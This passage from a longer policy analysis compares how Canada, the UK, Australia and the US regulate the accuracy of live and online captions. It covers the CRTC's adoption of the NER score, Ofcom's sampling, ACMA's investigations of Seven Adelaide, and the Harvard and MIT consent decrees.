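The first results came two years later, in the English Language Broadcasters Group's *Report on Efforts to Improve the Quality of Closed Captioning* (2014). Of the 265 live programmes its members scored, 19 percent reached a score of 95 percent. The median score was 91 percent for news, 87 for talk shows, 82.6 for magazine programmes, 81.1 for sports talk and 75 for sport. The pass rate varied between 11 and 26 percent from quarter to quarter with no upward trend, although broadcasters were pressing captioning companies for better scores and one broadcaster moved a programme to a new company.

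The broadcasters wanted the rule changed and chose the programmes themselves. But they could have reported better figures by scoring only news, and even the typical news programme failed.

The broadcasters' more serious complaint was that the rule made captions worse. Captioners who tried to write every word fell behind, then dropped whole sentences to catch up, which lowered both the score and the viewer's understanding. Captioners who paraphrased well also lost points. On a local CBC news programme, a reporter said that a company's monitor "has come up with a plan to restructure", and the caption read "has come up with a restructuring plan". Under the 2012 formula, that paraphrase counts as three errors in a 12-word sentence, an accuracy of 75 percent. In one weather report, the presenter spoke at more than 300 words a minute, and when the broadcasters later tried to caption it word for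 word, their software dropped words at random.

Another of the broadcasters' examples helps their case less. An excerpt from a CBC business programme scored 82 percent, with 22 errors in 122 words, and the broadcasters attributed about 16 of the errors to sensible paraphrase. But the host had spoken of concerns about "tapering in emerging markets", and the caption read "tapering and emerging markets". The error changes what investors were worried about, yet a verbatim count gives it no more weight than a missing "sort of".

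Scoring a half-hour programme with the simple formula initially took up to 20 hours of staff time, and difficult programmes still took eight hours or more after two years of practice. That is at least as long as the University of Melbourne's estimate for a full NER evaluation.

The broadcasters had tried to design a replacement that didn't penalise good paraphrase, but different people using it gave different scores. They proposed following the FCC instead, rating captions from "excellent" to "poor" on whether they gave an experience equivalent to the sound. The CRTC did not adopt the idea. In its *Call for comments on the English-language closed captioning quality standard* (2015), the CRTC noted that caption users had previously asked for verbatim captions, and it asked them whether paraphrase would sometimes serve them better.

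Nobody who replied defended the existing rule as effective or achievable. One viewer said a good captioner let them get through a half-hour newscast without feeling that they had missed the point of any story, and a count of wrong words can't measure that. Roots called the 2012 method "ineffective and unworkable" in *Understanding User Responses to Live Closed Captioning in Canada*, a report for the Canadian Association of the Deaf. Broadcasters themselves said that every English-language broadcaster was breaching its licence, according to the CRTC's *Call for comments regarding the English-language closed captioning quality standards* (2019). A standard that every station fails can't distinguish careless stations from careful ones, and the regulator could hardly punish the whole industry.

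### The NER trial

In December 2015 the broadcasters met an alliance of four organisations that speak for caption users, including the Canadian Hard of Hearing Association and the Canadian Association of the Deaf. The two sides formed what became known as the 2016 Working Group with two captioning companies and the Northern Alberta Institute of Technology, which trains captioners. The group asked the CRTC to suspend the 95 percent rule for two years while it tested a Canadian version of the NER score.

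The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer organisation, opposed leaving viewers without a binding standard. The CRTC's *English-language closed captioning quality standard related to the accuracy rate* (2016) concluded that the old rule was measurable but "neither sufficiently effective nor achievable". The CRTC suspended the rule until August 2019, but kept 95 percent as an expectation and kept the duty to score two programmes a month. The four largest broadcasters, Bell, Corus, Rogers and the CBC, were to score ten-minute segments from several genres by both methods to compare them.

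Early in the trial, evaluators with three hours of training gave inconsistent scores, so the working group had Romero-Fresco, who developed NER, train and certify them. According to GALMA's *NER certification for the assessment of live captioning quality in Canada*, ten candidates each scored six ten-minute excerpts of news, chat shows and sport, and had to come within 0.09 of an external evaluation. Certification made the scores more consistent, and the working group concluded that only certified evaluators should apply the standard.

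The deaf organisations ran a survey alongside the trial. Roots reports that 550 people took part, 330 of them deaf or hard of hearing, and each rated two captioned clips. The survey took almost two years and its budget rose from $141,250 to $193,825, partly because the questionnaire needed an American Sign Language version and the first translation wasn't good enough.

The decision that followed, the CRTC's *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards relating to the accuracy rate* (2019), contains no average scores from the trial. The CRTC relied on the consistency of certified evaluators and on the fact that other countries already used a pass mark of 98. SOVO, a captioning company, proposed 99, arguing that 98 was too lenient, but the CRTC saw no compelling reason to depart from the international figure. It adopted a tested method of measurement but, as in 2012, did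 not justify the pass mark by the accuracy Canadian captions were achieving.

### What Canada changed in NER

The Canadian guidelines keep the original deductions of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 but sort errors by their effect on the reader.

| Error type | Deduction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct edition | 0 | Padding left out, with the full meaning kept |
| Omission of detail | 0.25 | "This morning" missing from a report of a fire |
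| Benign error | 0.25 | "Deniss" for "Dennis" |
| Omission of main meaning | 0.5 | The whole report of the fire missing |
| Nonsense error | 0.5 | "DDNnn" for "Dennis" |
| False information | 1 | A clear statement that the speaker didn't make |

Evaluators ask a fixed series of questions about each idea in the programme. They first ask whether the caption conveys the full meaning without interrupting the reader. If it doesn't, they ask whether it makes a clear but false statement, and if not, whether the viewer has lost the main idea or only a detail. They then check for garbled words that interrupt reading, and don't deduct twice for the same fault. Henge Design, a consultancy, wanted to keep the original definitions because they help companies correct their mistakes. The CRTC sided with the working group, whose evaluators had found the new categories quicker to use and more consistent.

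The guidelines settle several questions that the FCC leaves to its staff's judgement. Evaluators note that a programme was hard to caption but make no allowance for it in the score, on the principle that if hearing viewers could make out the words, caption viewers should get their meaning. Evaluators also ignore how important the subject is, because they can't know a viewer's priorities. A wrong score in a curling match therefore counts as much as a wrong street in an evacuation notice. Ignoring importance makes scoring more consistent, but it means the score doesn't reflect how dangerous an error is.

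On-screen information counts in the scoring, so a wrong name in a caption is a benign error if a graphic corrects it. Leaving out sounds such as laughter or applause, or failing to mark a change of speaker, can lower the score. An error counts as false information if it makes someone appear to say something they disagree with.

Punctuation marks count as words in the total, which makes the limit slightly easier to meet. Suppose a ten-minute segment contains 1,500 captioned words and 150 punctuation marks. With a total of 1,650, a score of 98 allows 33 points of deductions instead of 30.

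Live sport, which had the worst scores under the old rule, benefits most from the new treatment of omissions. The guidelines count one player's sequence of actions as a single idea, so a captioner who skips it entirely loses half a point, however many words the commentator used. The Canadian Association of the Deaf's *User Experience of Play-by-Play Captioning in Fast-Paced Sports* (2024) supports this approach, finding that viewers did not understand more when they had more captions and that fast captions distracted them. But the CRTC's separate speed standard still requires verbatim captions and allows editing only as a last resort, so it discourages captioners from leaving words out even when doing so can earn a high NER score.

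### Who chooses the programmes and who marks them

The new score became an expectation in September 2019 and a requirement in March 2020. Each month a broadcaster must score two live programmes. One must be news, if the broadcaster shows any, and the other must fairly represent its live output. The evaluator scores ten minutes of each programme, which adds up to four hours of captions a year.

The broadcaster picks both programmes. The Captioning Group, which supplies live captions, warned that stations could choose their best work and asked for random selection. The CRTC declined because nobody had reported problems with the existing practice. But that practice developed under the earlier rule, which broadcasters wanted to show was unworkable, so they had little reason to hide bad results. They have more reason to hide them once the limit is within reach.

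Evaluators must hold a certificate. The Canadian Broadcast Standards Council, an industry body, oversees certification through a panel of two broadcaster representatives, two caption users and the council's chair. Keeble Media, whose owner co-chaired the working group, received funding to train deaf and hard of hearing people as evaluators. The CRTC welcomed this as a way for caption users to judge the service themselves. The rules don't require an outside evaluator, and TVO, Ontario's public educational broadcaster, has a certified employee.

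By 30 November each year, broadcasters must send the CRTC the data and a video file for every programme they scored, with an account of their efforts to improve. They must also publish the data, and American viewers have no comparable source. Bell Media's *Live closed captioning* page, for example, offers reports on individual programmes.

A station that fails the standard faces mild consequences. The working group had proposed that the station and its captioning company discuss every programme that scored below 98 and report what they would change. The CRTC dropped this as unnecessary, since reports would now be annual. The CRTC also allows for occasional equipment faults and human errors, as long as they don't form a pattern. If it learns of a problem, usually from a complaint, it can demand the monthly scores. It may impose further requirements, such as more monitoring, on a station that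 repeatedly fails, but the decision doesn't mention fines.

### Small stations and speech recognition

A group of independent local stations asked for a minimum score of 97 for four years and two scored programmes a quarter instead of two a month. Some of them used automated captions to save money, and early tests suggested that the software would have difficulty reaching 98. The CRTC refused, partly because it thought that a lower minimum would give those stations' viewers worse captions. It also pointed out that NER was designed for respeaking, which uses speech recognition. This argument is weak, because software recognises a respeaker's clear dictation more easily than a programme's original sound.

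Later scores suggest that the refusal did little harm. In a 2023 conference presentation, Romero-Fresco and Fresno gave averages of 98.3 for two members of the group, Jim Pattison and the Miracle Channel, based on 31 and 24 samples from 2021 and 2022. They put automatic captions in general close to 98, and slightly above 98 with human assistance. TVO reported an average of 99.35 for the year to November 2025 and said its scores had improved after it replaced respeakers with ASR. These are averages, so individual programmes may have failed, and TVO's figure is self-reported. Still, stations could meet a limit that some of them had called too high for software, and the CRTC did not need a separate rule for ASR.

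### French kept 85 percent

The CRTC set the French rule in December 2011, on the advice of the French working group. It uses the same word count as the abandoned English rule, but the minimum is 85 percent instead of 95. French broadcasters generally captioned live programmes with speech recognition, whereas English ones mostly used stenographers, and the CRTC says it tailored the standards to these techniques. Speech recognition was less accurate but faster, so the French standards allow more errors but an average lag of only five seconds, a second less than for English captions.

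The French rule of 85 percent avoided the failure of the English 95 percent rule. In 2014 the English Language Broadcasters Group found that most of its programmes clustered around a median of 85 percent, so about half of them would have passed the French rule. But at 150 words a minute, 85 percent allows about 22 errors a minute, three times as many as 95 percent, and French-speaking viewers need accurate captions just as much. The CRTC accepted different rates for the two languages even though it had rejected different rates for different technologies within the English market.

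A limit based on what technology can do also needs revision when the technology improves. In 2016 a Quebec organisation of French caption users sent the CRTC examples of poor captions, and the regulator referred the matter to its hearings on broadcasters' licences. The French figure is still on the CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing* page, unchanged, beside the English score, although speech recognition has improved greatly since 2011. Comparing the two doesn't show which audience is better served, because the French figure is based on a count of words, while the English score takes into account how much meaning is lost.

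### Streaming services in 2026

In May 2026 the CRTC extended its caption rules to online streaming but left out the score it had spent years developing. *Regulatory policy for closed captioning provided by online streaming undertakings* (2026) covers services that must register with the CRTC, generally those whose corporate group earns at least $10 million a year from broadcasting in Canada. They have one year to caption all their new original programmes, four years to caption 80 percent of their catalogues and five to caption everything. The CRTC proposed to enforce the policy through orders that would take effect in May 2027.

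Captions for new original recorded programmes must be 100 percent accurate, including spelling, sounds, music and who is speaking, "to the fullest extent possible". The draft orders require services to "attain" 100 percent rather than target it, which brings back the problem that the CRTC avoided in 2012. Under a literal reading, one typing error in a ten-hour series is a breach. In practice, the requirement can only mean that services must correct the errors they find, much like the American allowance for de minimis errors.

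Live programmes and programmes from other suppliers have no required accuracy rate on streaming services. For live programmes, the CRTC found no agreement on how to measure accuracy or what rate to require. Some disability organisations and streaming services wanted the television standards, but one objection was that nobody outside Canada uses the Canadian version of NER. There were also only 22 certified evaluators in July 2025. The same match may therefore need a score of 98 on television but have no minimum on a streaming service. Streaming services must instead report each year which internal standards they use for their own live captions and how many complaints they received.

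The policy discusses ASR but sets no separate rules for it. Disability organisations told the CRTC that automated captions were worse without human oversight. The regulator cited this as a reason for the long deadlines, because an immediate duty to caption whole catalogues would have overwhelmed human captioners and pushed services towards software. It also hopes that better software will fill the gaps in captioning for programmes from other suppliers, and plans to reconsider accuracy rates for those programmes when that happens. Until it does, a service may use ASR to caption thousands of old films with no human check and no accuracy limit.

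With so few numbers, the CRTC relies more on the people who read the captions. It expects each service to consult deaf, DeafBlind and hard of hearing people every year about captions specifically, not just accessibility in general. It reasoned that their advice would help put the policy into practice, and the Accessible Canada Act makes their involvement a principle of such policies. Users can identify problems that no Canadian score covers, such as a captions button that is hard to find in a menu.

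The CRTC expects services to consult users but doesn't require it, and the annual reports don't have to include what users said. Services had warned of "consultation fatigue", so the CRTC let them combine these meetings with others the Act already requires. Most disability organisations also wanted a permanent working group, but the CRTC declined to require one because it was unclear who would lead it and what it would do. There was no such uncertainty about the television group in 2016, when the CRTC required the four largest broadcasters to keep taking part.

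## Sampled scores in the United Kingdom and rulings on single programmes in Australia

Canada made a weighted score of 98 compulsory for live television. Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, had already used the same score to measure live captions on the main channels between 2013 and 2015. It published the results but never required broadcasters to reach 98. When a viewer complains about a programme in Australia, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) compares the captions with the sound and decides, without using a score, whether deaf viewers could have followed them.

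### Measuring without a target

Ofcom's caption quotas took effect at the end of 2004 and rose over ten years to 80 percent of programmes on most channels. To meet them, broadcasters had to caption far more live television, and viewers kept complaining about the captions. Ofcom's *The quality of live subtitling* (2013) cites a survey by the charity Action on Hearing Loss in which delay was the most common complaint. One viewer wrote that the newsreader had gone on to the next item before the captions appeared. Almost as many people complained about errors, and one remembered captions that reported 800 deaths when a later bulletin reported eight.

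Ofcom proposed that broadcasters measure their live captions and that Ofcom publish the results. It set no targets because it didn't know what broadcasters could reasonably achieve. It also refused to merge accuracy, speed and delay into one score for each broadcaster, which "might conceal more than it would reveal".

Several broadcasters saw little point in the exercise. Sky expected better technology to do more than compulsory reports would, and the BBC thought the work was out of proportion to the number of complaints. Ofcom replied in *Measuring the quality of live subtitling* (2013) that captioning companies already sent the larger broadcasters reports on speed and accuracy. But viewers and rival broadcasters couldn't see those reports, and the companies might not all count errors the same way. Ofcom expected the new measurements to take a few working days every six months.

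The BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5 and Sky took part. Ofcom chose the samples at random from programmes they had shown in the previous 60 days, so no broadcaster could assign its best captioner to a programme it knew would be sampled. Canadian broadcasters choose their own samples. The British broadcasters or their contractors graded the errors with the NER score and measured the captions' speed and delay. Ofcom also asked about technical failures, such as captions that froze or disappeared, and about recorded programmes that arrived too late for offline captions.

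A small team at the University of Roehampton then checked the measurements for accuracy and consistency. Romero-Fresco, one of the two designers of the NER score, worked there, so the team knew the method as well as anyone but was not a neutral judge of whether 98 was the right pass mark.

### Four rounds of results

In the first round, the broadcasters measured 60 ten-minute clips from news, entertainment and chat shows, containing about 103,000 words, according to Ofcom (2014). The whole exercise covered 300 programmes and 78,000 captions, and *Accessing communication* (2016), an article about it, calls this the largest analysis of live captions ever conducted.

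| Samples from | Accuracy (NER) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2013 | 76 percent of programmes at 98 or above | 5.6 seconds |
| April–May 2014 | 74 percent at 98 or above | 5.8 seconds |
| October–November 2014 | 77 percent at 98 or above | 5.1 seconds |
| Final round, 2015 | Average score of 98.55 | 5.6 seconds |

*Fostering access for all through respeaking at live events* (Moores, 2020) gives an average score of 98.38 for all four rounds. Ofcom described accuracy as good, which was true on average, but about a quarter of the programmes in each of the first three rounds scored below 98. The shares that reached 98 in those rounds (74, 76 and 77 percent) differ by only one or two programmes out of 60 or 72, so they show no clear improvement. Ofcom's first announcement described 98 percent as the share of words that were accurate, which is not what an NER score measures.

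Delay was the more obvious failure. Ofcom's guidelines recommended a maximum of three seconds, but when it consulted in 2013 almost nobody believed that broadcasters could achieve this. Organisations of deaf people still wanted to keep the figure because it might encourage broadcasters to try harder, and broadcasters accepted it as long as it didn't become a target. SEENIT's *Ofcom says too many subtitles are delayed* reports that only four of the 72 programmes in the second round had a delay under three seconds, and one delay reached 21 seconds. Scripted passages also lowered the averages, because the captioner can release prepared text as the presenter reads it. Moores reports that the delay averaged seven to eight seconds without such text.

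The average speed of the captions stayed below the recommended maximum of 180 words a minute. Before the exercise, the BBC had told Ofcom that its own spot checks over the past year had found no live captions faster than 170. In the third round, however, Ofcom reported short bursts above 200 words a minute in nearly all the programmes. The analysts then recalculated accuracy, counting text above that speed as an error. A reader who can't keep up with a burst misses words just as if the captioner had left them out. After the recalculation, 68 percent of programmes scored below 98, so the pass rate fell from 77 percent to about 32 percent.

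The final round suggested a cause. The Limping Chicken's *Ofcom publishes fourth report into live subtitles, saying delay is too long* (2015) explains that broadcasters were often speeding up prepared captions to reduce the delay. If Ofcom had published figures for delay alone, this would have looked like an improvement.

### What the broadcasters changed

During the two years, broadcasters used more block captions, which show several words at once and are easier to read than words that scroll across the screen. They also cut the number of recorded programmes with live captions, and outages became fewer and shorter. But the average delay was the same in the final round as in the first.

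Responses to the 2013 consultation suggested that delaying live broadcasts by 30 seconds or less would give captioners time to correct errors and match the text to the speech. Broadcasters in the Netherlands and Belgium routinely used shorter delays. British broadcasters strongly opposed the idea, citing viewers' trust, technical complexity and competition from other media, although some already delayed programmes to catch swearing. Ofcom asked them to consider trials, and by 2015 it was suggesting trials only in off-peak hours. At the end of the exercise, the BBC and Channel 4 were planning to use small delays that already existed in transmission to bring captions closer to the speech. Publishing the scores encouraged broadcasters to make changes they found acceptable, but it could not force them to add a delay to live programmes.

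Ofcom also decided to commission a study of how viewers would balance speed, accuracy and delay, after four rounds in which these qualities had conflicted. In 2013 it had rejected requests from the BBC and Sky for such a study, thinking it would add little.

### The present British rules

The score of 98 was never binding. When Ofcom revised its code and guidelines, the research group GALMA asked it to recommend a minimum NER score of 98 for live captions. Ofcom declined in *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services* (2024) because it lacked enough evidence about which accuracy levels broadcasters could achieve and measure across all types of programme. Its own exercise had produced such evidence, but the figures were nine years old by then and the original design had left out sport. There were no newer figures partly because Ofcom had planned only two years of measurements.

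The code now makes clear that captions count towards a channel's quota only if their quality is good enough. Ofcom judges this case by case, considering accuracy, timing, readability, presentation, the description of sounds and whether the programme was live. It acts mainly when problems are frequent or significant. Like the American system, this one sets quality duties without numerical thresholds, but a British broadcaster with poor captions also risks missing its quota. In practice Ofcom has acted when captions were absent. According to its *Television and on-demand programme services* report for 2022, it found Channel 4 in breach of its licence after a failure in autumn 2021 disrupted captions, signing and audio description.

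The guidelines, which are recommendations, contain one number for live captions, an average delay of no more than 4.5 seconds, which replaced the three-second maximum in 2024. Ofcom chose a figure that some broadcasters had already achieved, reasoning that an unrealistic target wouldn't encourage anyone to improve. The National Association of Deafened People wanted to keep three seconds, while Sky thought 4.5 to 6.5 seconds more realistic for some programmes. Ofcom removed its figures for reading speed because research by GALMA and research by the BBC conflicted.

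The old guidelines told broadcasters to review the captions of recorded programmes for accuracy before showing them. When Ofcom proposed deleting this, the BBC objected that reviews mattered more now that companies were using ASR, which it associated with lower accuracy. It also warned that later monitoring would probably consist only of spot checks. Ofcom deleted the sentence anyway and instead recommended that broadcasters have processes for reviewing quality before and after transmission. A sample check could count as such a process, so a broadcaster could follow the guidelines and still show some ASR captions that nobody has read.

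Ofcom took the same approach to streaming in May 2026, when it published a draft code for services with more than 500,000 monthly users in the United Kingdom. These services would have to caption 20 percent of their programmes in the first year in which quotas apply and 80 percent from the fourth. The draft sets no error limit, and Ofcom (2026) writes that it is "open to the use of different technologies" as long as the quality is high enough, which it will again judge case by case. Services will have to report on quality every year, but the draft doesn't prescribe a common measure, so the reports may be no easier to compare than the private ones that Ofcom criticised in 2013. The consultation closed in August, and Ofcom expected to publish the final version later in 2026, according to SCL's *Ofcom consults on new content and accessibility standards for streaming services* (2026).

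### Readable, accurate and comprehensible

The Australian regulator has rejected the NER score as a test of compliance, although GALMA had told Ofcom that a minimum score of 98 matched practice and legislation in Europe, Australia and North America. GALMA's claim is true of Canada.

Australian television stations must follow the Television Captioning Standard 2023 as a condition of their licences. ACMA reviewed the 2013 standard, concluded that it was working and remade it without substantial changes, according to AdNews' *ACMA remakes TV captioning standard following review*. Captions must be readable, accurate and comprehensible, so that they are "meaningful to deaf and hard of hearing viewers".

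The standard lists factors for judging whether captions are readable, accurate and comprehensible. Readability covers fonts, colours, punctuation, line breaks and whether the text hides a speaker's face. For accuracy, ACMA asks whether captions give speech word for word where possible and otherwise keep its actual meaning. Accuracy also covers important sounds and tones of voice. Comprehensibility includes spelling, identifying the speakers, leaving enough time to read and matching the captions to the speech, so a long delay can make captions incomprehensible even if every word is right. The only number in these lists is a limit of three lines of text.

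ACMA considers the cumulative effect of all the factors on the programme as a whole. But if a programme consists of unrelated segments, ACMA judges each one separately. In a news bulletin, perfect captions on a politics story can't make up for missing captions on a flood story, as they could if the scores were averaged.

Australian law also prevents ACMA from accepting lower quality for a particular kind of programme, such as sport. ACMA still considers the difficulties of live captioning and expects some delay in a fast match. A programme that fails the standard doesn't count towards the station's captioning obligations. American petitioners asked the FCC for a similar rule in 2004 but didn't get one.

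### A bulletin that scored 98.87 and failed

On 20 June 2024 a viewer complained about the six o'clock news on Channel Seven in Adelaide, calling the captions "Not good but not as bad as others in the past". ACMA's *Investigation report no. BI-697* (2025) divides the hour-long bulletin into 41 segments and finds that seven of them failed the standard. Those seven made up just under eight of the 44 minutes of news.

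In one story, a speaker said she had experienced sexual harassment or assault at work more times than she could count on both hands. The caption broke off at "I have experienced it more times than I can". The captions lagged by up to 11 seconds, and on six occasions a new speaker was talking while the previous speaker's words were still on the screen. In a sports item, a line saying that a football tournament was "fast becoming the tournament that keeps on delivering" appeared as "And it's fast". In the weather report, 6 of 24 sentences were missing, and eight millimetres of rain in the city became "It millimetres in the city".

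Seven blamed a fault in the equipment of the respeaker, who worked for its captioning company, AI-Media. Seven's own "NER-style calculation" gave the bulletin a score of 99 before the fault and 98.87 after it, both above the usual pass mark. Seven added that the weather graphics had been correct and that live captions could never be completely accurate.

ACMA replied that the NER score was "not relevant" because it measures accuracy but not delay or readability. The graphics gave viewers some of the forecast but not the full meaning of what the presenter said.

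The weather report also shows how lenient the score can be on accuracy itself. Suppose the 24 sentences had 12 words each and the captions were perfect apart from the six missing sentences. At half a point per missing sentence, the deduction would be 3 points from 216 captioned words. The score would be 98.6, so the report would pass with a quarter of its sentences missing.

The station also relied on an exemption in the Broadcasting Services Act for significant technical difficulties that it could not reasonably have foreseen. ACMA accepted that nobody could have foreseen the equipment fault, since a test before the programme had found no problem, and it disregarded the errors that came from the fault alone. But the respeaker had tried to fix the fault on air instead of reporting it to the coordinator on duty, which made the delay worse and caused further errors. ACMA attributed these to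 human error and poor procedure, so six segments still breached the standard. Seven objected that the station would now lose its exemption whenever a person tried to solve a technical problem.

The ruling names no penalty. Seven had already taken the equipment out of service, counselled the respeaker and reminded its captioning staff of the rules.

### When the captioner is software

Six months later, the same station's bulletin failed again, this time with automated captions. On 15 December 2024 the captioning system kept losing its internet connection. Captions dropped out, and random words unrelated to the news appeared on screen. ACMA's *7News Adelaide breaches captioning rules* (2025) again reports seven faulty segments, totalling about eight minutes. ACMA accepted that the station could not have foreseen the problem and took no enforcement action. Seven stopped using the automated system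 for live captions in Adelaide.

The two bulletins lost about the same amount of news. The June failure remained a breach because a person had made a mistake, while the December failure involved only machines and was exempt. That distinction makes sense for a rare fault, but it becomes awkward once software does most of the captioning, because more failures will then be technical. The word "foreseen" limits the exemption. A station that buys ASR knows the software will mishear names, so it shouldn't be able to claim the exemption for ordinary recognition errors, and a second lost connection would be harder to excuse than the first.

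Separate faults can add up to a poor service. An overloaded server also interrupted the station's captions on 20 October, between the two bulletins, according to ACMA's *Seven Adelaide breached captioning rules* (2025). Viewers in Adelaide therefore had three faulty bulletins in six months, each with a different cause.

ACMA can go further when it finds a breach. In June 2021 Seven's Melbourne station broadcast a government press conference about COVID-19 and severe weather with misspelt suburb names and missing words in the captions. ACMA's *Channel Seven Melbourne breaches captioning rules* (2023) describes how, because of this one broadcast, the station gave a court-enforceable undertaking to commission regular independent audits of its captions.

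### What samples find and what complaints find

ACMA examined an entire hour of television after one short complaint. The viewer didn't have to identify any errors. The FCC would have waited for a pattern of complaints. Because ACMA compares the captions with the sound, it can also find false statements in the captions that deaf viewers miss. It learns why captions failed, which can't be determined from a score. A British analyst would have recorded the long delays in the Adelaide bulletin, but not that the respeaker should have called the coordinator.

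The Australian method fails if the station hasn't kept adequate records. In 2021 a viewer complained that captions on *Dancing with the Stars* were too small and covered the contestants' faces. TV Tonight's *ACMA investigates Dancing with the Stars over captioning* (2022) reports that ACMA couldn't rule on the captions because Seven's records were inadequate. ACMA had also found phrases missing from the captions of a 2024 episode of the drama *Chicago Med* on WIN Television in Queensland, and in 2026 a viewer complained that the problem was "happening again". According to Mediaweek's *WIN Television breaches captioning record keeping rules*, WIN had not kept the records for six episodes, so ACMA found a breach of the record-keeping rules instead. Ofcom avoided this problem by drawing its samples from the 60 days for which broadcasters had to keep recordings.

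Random samples show how good captions usually are, including on programmes nobody complains about. Ofcom's sampling found the bursts of fast text, although broadcasters had seen no sign of a speed problem in their own checks. But ten hours of clips every six months will miss most serious failures in individual programmes. Ofcom's exercise also ended in 2015, before ASR had become common in live captioning, and no comparable British figures exist for the change from respeakers to software.

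Australian rulings don't show how common bad captions are. Three breaches in Adelaide may mean that the station was worse than others or that it had a more persistent viewer. The rulings also leave stations unsure where the limit lies. Seven complained that the system demands "100% compliance". ACMA denies being unreasonable, but it has never published the number of missing sentences that makes a segment fail. It planned to discuss a trial of a numerical measure with broadcasters and deaf organisations after its 2023 review (Knox, 2023, *ACMA remakes TV captioning standard*). In the Adelaide ruling, ACMA said that it doesn't use the NER score to assess compliance.

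## Accuracy of online captions in United States lawsuits and settlements

The FCC's four caption quality standards for television do not cover university lectures, council meetings or podcasts that appear only online. When captions for this material are missing or unreadable, deaf people have relied on general disability law instead, often through lawsuits by the National Association of the Deaf (NAD). No American law requires a particular accuracy rate for these captions, so courts, agencies and settling parties have had to describe good captions in other ways.

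### Communication that is "as effective"

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits discrimination against disabled people. Its regulations for state and local governments require communication with disabled people to be "as effective as communications with others". The accessibility consultant LoPresti (2026), in *Captions, audio description and CART are separate purchases*, explains that the right aid depends on how the person communicates, the length and complexity of what people are saying, and the context, and that a public body must give "primary consideration" to what the disabled person requests. That may be communication access realtime translation (CART), in which a trained captioner transcribes a meeting or class. The ADA's rules for private organisations also require effective communication.

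Automatic captions with three wrong words in every hundred may be good enough for a recorded tour of a park but not for a defendant in court, who has to answer a question seconds after it appears. Effective communication depends on how important the subject is, which Canada's NER guidelines tell evaluators to ignore. The disadvantage of this standard is that a university can't look up the required accuracy before it buys captions, and a deaf viewer who finds them inadequate has to persuade the university or a judge.

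### Web guidelines without an accuracy figure

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Each requirement, or "success criterion", belongs to level A, AA or AAA, and American rules generally call for A and AA. Criterion 1.2.2 (level A) requires captions on recorded video with sound, and criterion 1.2.4 (level AA) requires them on live video. A recorded podcast needs only a transcript. None of these criteria sets a limit on caption errors or delay.

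W3C's explanatory pages are more demanding, but they are advice, not part of the standard. *Captions (Prerecorded)* calls for captions that identify speakers and describe meaningful sounds. Under *Technique F8*, text that leaves out dialogue or important sounds doesn't count as captions. Captioners may simplify what people say as long as they preserve it "in essence", so a paraphrase that breaks the FCC's rule for recorded television can be acceptable on a website.

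W3C's *Captions/Subtitles* states that automatic captions usually need significant editing and do not meet accessibility requirements unless someone confirms they are fully accurate. In its example, a caption leaves out the word "not" and so contradicts the speaker. In a ten-minute video with 1,500 spoken words, that one error would still leave word accuracy at 99.93 percent.

No regulator requires full accuracy for live captions. In practice, it means a person has to check the captions before publication. An editor can do this for a recorded lecture but not for a live meeting, where W3C says only that professional captioners usually do the work. W3C's advice also singles out software, although a captioner can omit "not" too. Singling out software made sense when automatic captions contained several times as many errors as human ones. There is less reason to check only the software's work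 now that the best engines match human captioners on clear speech.

### Harvard and MIT

In February 2015 the NAD and three deaf or hard of hearing people sued Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over missing and bad captions on the lectures, courses and other videos that both universities offered free to the public. Robertson's order in *National Association of the Deaf et al v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* describes the claim as a lack of captions or "unintelligible captioning".

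MIT asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a website is not a "place of public accommodation", the ADA's term for a business or institution open to the public, and that the plaintiffs had not connected the videos closely enough to anything MIT provided at a physical location. It also disputed the claim under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. According to the National Association of the Deaf's *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2020), the court let most of the case continue in March 2019. It dismissed only the claims about videos that came entirely from unaffiliated third parties, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for other people's content.

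Harvard and MIT then settled without admitting liability, so the court never decided how accurate their captions had to be. The terms are in two court-enforceable settlements, one for each university, both titled *Consent Decree* (2020) and from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts.

| | Harvard | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Equal to that of a captioning vendor such as 3PlayMedia | The same |
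| New videos | Captions on videos posted from 1 December 2019 | Captions on videos posted from 60 days after the decree takes effect |
| Earlier videos posted since 1 January 2019 | Captions within two years, or sooner on request | Captions within one year, or sooner on request |
| Videos posted before 2019 | Captions within 5 business days of a request | Captions within 7 business days of a request |
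| Missing captions or "material errors" | Repair within 10 business days of a report | Repair within 7 business days of a report |
| Length of decree | Three and a half years | Three and a half years |

Both decrees also require captions to follow "industry standards" for synchronicity, completeness and placement, the other three qualities in the FCC's television rules. The universities must provide "industry-standard" live captions for major live-streamed events.

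The accuracy clause is practical because a university can meet it by hiring a captioning company, and the standard rises if the companies improve. But it ties a legal duty to whatever a commercial supplier offers. The decrees don't say which of a vendor's services counts, although a vendor may sell both edited captions and cheaper automatic ones. They don't define an error or a "material" error, or require anyone to test a sample. The universities had to send the NAD confidential reports every six months on the requests they received and the minutes of video they captioned, but not on accuracy.

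The duty to be accurate therefore depended on the repair process. Any member of the public could report an error, including a hearing person who noticed a false figure. If the university repaired the captions before the deadline, it had not violated the decree. This encouraged quick corrections, but errors that nobody reported could remain. The decrees covered only public material, and MIT handled captions for enrolled students' classes through a separate student accommodations process.

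A university could also remove a video instead of captioning it, after making a good-faith effort to add captions. When the Justice Department ordered the University of California, Berkeley, to caption its public videos, the university had already taken a similar route by restricting access to thousands of them, and the order then no longer applied to those videos, as Claims Journal (2020) reports. Television companies had warned the FCC of a similar effect, saying that strict rules would lead to fewer programmes. But the burden at Berkeley was a large archive without proper captions, not the difference between, say, 97 and 99 percent accuracy. Harvard and MIT reduced that burden by captioning their oldest videos only on request, and the NAD promised not to encourage people to request videos they didn't want to watch.

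### Where 99 percent comes from

Neither the ADA nor WCAG contains the widely quoted figure of 99 percent. LoPresti traces it to a sample calculation in the FCC's 2014 best practices. These are part of the Code of Federal Regulations, so the figure appears in federal law, but only as an illustration. The FCC calls the practices voluntary, and the passage with the calculation is addressed to companies that caption live television.

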